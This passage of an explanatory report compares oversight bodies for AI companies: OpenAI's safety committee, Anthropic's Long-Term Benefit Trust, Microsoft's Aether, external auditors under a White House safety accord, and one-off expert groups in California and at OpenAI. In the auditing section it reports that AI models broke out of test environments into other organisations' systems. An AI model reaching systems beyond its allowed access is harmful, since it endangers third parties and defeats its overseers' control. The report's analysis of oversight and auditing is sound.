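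Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee is much more powerful than DeepMind's reviewers but far less visible. If it has never delayed anything, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's products were all safe enough or the members were too easily satisfied. Even a delay that the committee did impose might look to them like an ordinary engineering problem.

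### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's board members but does not approve products. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to bring expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to prepare for the sale, divides control among several groups:

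- **The Trust** generally elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. These shares carry no right to profits and no vote on other matters.
- **The seven founders** share control of a single share with 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to shareholders generally, including the choice of the remaining directors.
- **Employees** who are not founders have shares that vote only on certain limited matters.
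- **Strategic business partners** mainly hold shares without votes.

The last rule matters because some partners have a large stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, and that Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. The Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission from pressure by such partners.

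But a right to appoint directors has an effect only if its holder uses it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. Shareholders had elected three directors, and the Trust was entitled to elect four. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie. For about five months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own, although the Trust could have filled the seat at any time.

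The Trust must also receive advance notice of certain decisions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops suggests this notice gives the Trust time to act through its directors. The Trust cannot forbid the transfer directly, so it would have to persuade the directors it had chosen or replace them.

Mowshowitz (2026) identifies another limit on the Trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concludes from the share documents that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair on the evidence. Directors who oversee a company's finances and leadership can prevent some disasters, but they may not know enough to challenge a safety test.

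Trustees can also move into the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and left the same year to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Anthropic. Sara Johansen similarly moved from OpenAI's council to its staff, but a trustee's move matters more because trustees help choose the people who oversee the company's managers. Cuéllar stepped down before taking the job, and nothing suggests that the prospect of it influenced his decisions as a trustee, though a waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt.

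### Microsoft's Aether committee

Microsoft instead set up an internal committee, Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), in 2017 to advise its senior leaders on AI ethics. Researchers, engineers and lawyers from across the company studied subjects such as fairness, reliability and sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft later gave a separate Office of Responsible AI the job of setting company-wide rules.

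Employees who review a product can talk to its developers, read the code and learn about unannounced plans without the negotiations over secrecy that delayed or limited several outside boards.

Aether seems to have had some effect on Microsoft's business. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who led it, said in 2018 that the company had turned down significant sales because of the committee's advice and had restricted what some other customers could do with its technology. The public record shows no sacrifice this large by OpenAI on the advice of its council. But Horvitz did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check how much money Microsoft gave up or whether it had other reasons to refuse the sales.

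Members of such a committee also depend on Microsoft for their salaries and promotions, so if they tell a senior executive that a contract is unethical and the executive signs it anyway, they cannot easily go to the newspapers. An internal committee is therefore better at finding problems early than at reassuring people who already distrust the company. It could work well alongside an outside board, which would know less but could speak more freely.

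### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six American companies signed a two-page safety agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

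1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody acts.

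The agreement created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. They promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for their board committees to review compliance by the same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

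The order of these dates is odd, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to check against. The directors could also meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due, when there would be little to review. Hiring auditors early might still help if they use January to learn how each company works.

The result of an audit depends heavily on the standard used. Suppose a company's standard requires it to test every model for hacking ability before release and to record the results. The auditor picks ten models, finds ten complete records and reports that the company has met the standard. If one of those models had broken into another company's computers during its test, because staff had left the test system connected to the internet, the company would still pass, since the standard required only that it run the tests and record the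 results.

An adviser could have asked why the standard did not cover the test system. They might also have asked whether the company should build a model with that ability, or how much risk to strangers is acceptable, and no audit can answer those two questions. The danger in the example is real. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The White House agreement calls on companies to prevent such access, but somebody still has to turn that aim into a rule specific enough for an auditor to check.

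Unlike advisers, auditors can spend weeks on the evidence, and they work to a clear standard, which makes it harder for either side to change the question halfway through. An advisory body can hire this kind of help, as DeepMind's reviewers did.

The companies may also write the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They should be involved, because they know the technology better than almost anyone else. But if a company helps to write the standard and then chooses and pays the auditor, the public will learn little from a good report. Giving outside experts a say over the standard would make it more credible.

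Auditors have noticed some of these problems. In Fortune, Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) argued that the deal had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), called for rules to keep firms that audit properly from losing business to firms that don't. Both auditors could gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but they are right that a company can shop around for an easy auditor if nobody sets a minimum standard for audits.

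### One-off groups in California and at OpenAI

A government or company can appoint experts to advise on a single question and then disband. On 23 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, named four people to advise on recommendations that the state must prepare under his recent executive order on AI. They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

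The questions before Newsom's experts are unusually specific, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). One proposal would place independent experts inside AI companies to verify their safety claims, and another would make companies develop an emergency shutdown for their most advanced models. The state is also considering whether its definition of a critical safety incident should cover a loss of control over an AI system, such as the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that year. Newsom's experts can only advise on these proposals.

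A one-off expert group succeeded in California. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Newsom asked several academics, including Cuéllar, to study how the state should regulate the most advanced AI. They published their report in June 2025, and in September he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew on it. The group got a faster and clearer result than most standing committees. Newsom had political reasons to sign a milder law after his veto, so the academics do not deserve all the credit, but they gave legislators a respected text to work from.

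That group had finished its work by the time of the Hugging Face attack, so Newsom had to appoint new people to consider whether the definitions in the state's rules were broad enough. A standing committee could have raised the question itself, perhaps before the attack, and its members would have remembered why the earlier definitions were written as they were.

OpenAI similarly appointed a commission in April 2025 to advise on the charitable work of the nonprofit that controlled it. At the time, OpenAI was trying to change its corporate structure and faced criticism over the nonprofit's future. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, convened the commission, and its members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who later joined the well-being council. The commission heard from more than 500 people in nonprofits and community groups and delivered its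 report in July. OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for such groups the next day.

The speed may mean that OpenAI was quick to take good advice, or that it planned the fund while the commission was still writing. The timetable alone doesn't show which. The commission's task was also narrower than the public argument. Its members advised on how the nonprofit could do good with its money, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over who would control the company.

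OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, three months after the report. The commission's role had ended by then, so it could not formally assess whether the new foundation followed its advice. DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, were still in place a year later to check on their recommendations.

Besides speed, a short appointment has other advantages. Well-known people who would refuse a three-year commitment may agree to three months of work. Members also don't need the host to reappoint them, so they have less reason to soften their criticism. But they have little time to learn how an organisation works and must rely heavily on what it tells them. One-off groups suit questions with a natural end, such as what a new law should contain, but are a poor choice for products that change every few months.

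### Who can do what

The table compares the powers of these bodies with those of OpenAI's well-being council, a typical company advisory committee. A body with "No stated right" to do something may still be able to do it if its host allows it.

| Body | Can it stop a decision? | Can it see confidential material? | Can it publish? | Can it demand an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | No | Yes, when OpenAI chooses to brief it | No stated right | No |
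| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes for individual posts, no for policies | It can question Meta about its cases | Yes | Yes, Meta has promised public responses |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, it can delay a release together with the full board | Yes, the company's leaders brief it | Its proceedings are confidential | Yes, by delaying a release until OpenAI deals with its concerns |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly, by electing and removing directors | It gets advance notice of certain decisions | No stated right | Only through the directors it elects |
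| Microsoft's Aether committee | No, it advises senior leaders | Yes, as employees | No stated right | No stated right |
| External auditors under the White House agreement | No | They need to, but the companies have not published the terms | No stated right, they report to a committee of directors | The directors are supposed to make sure the company fixes problems |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission | No | No stated right | Yes, it produced a public report | No |
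| California's four experts | No | No stated right | No stated right, they advise on the state's recommendations | No |
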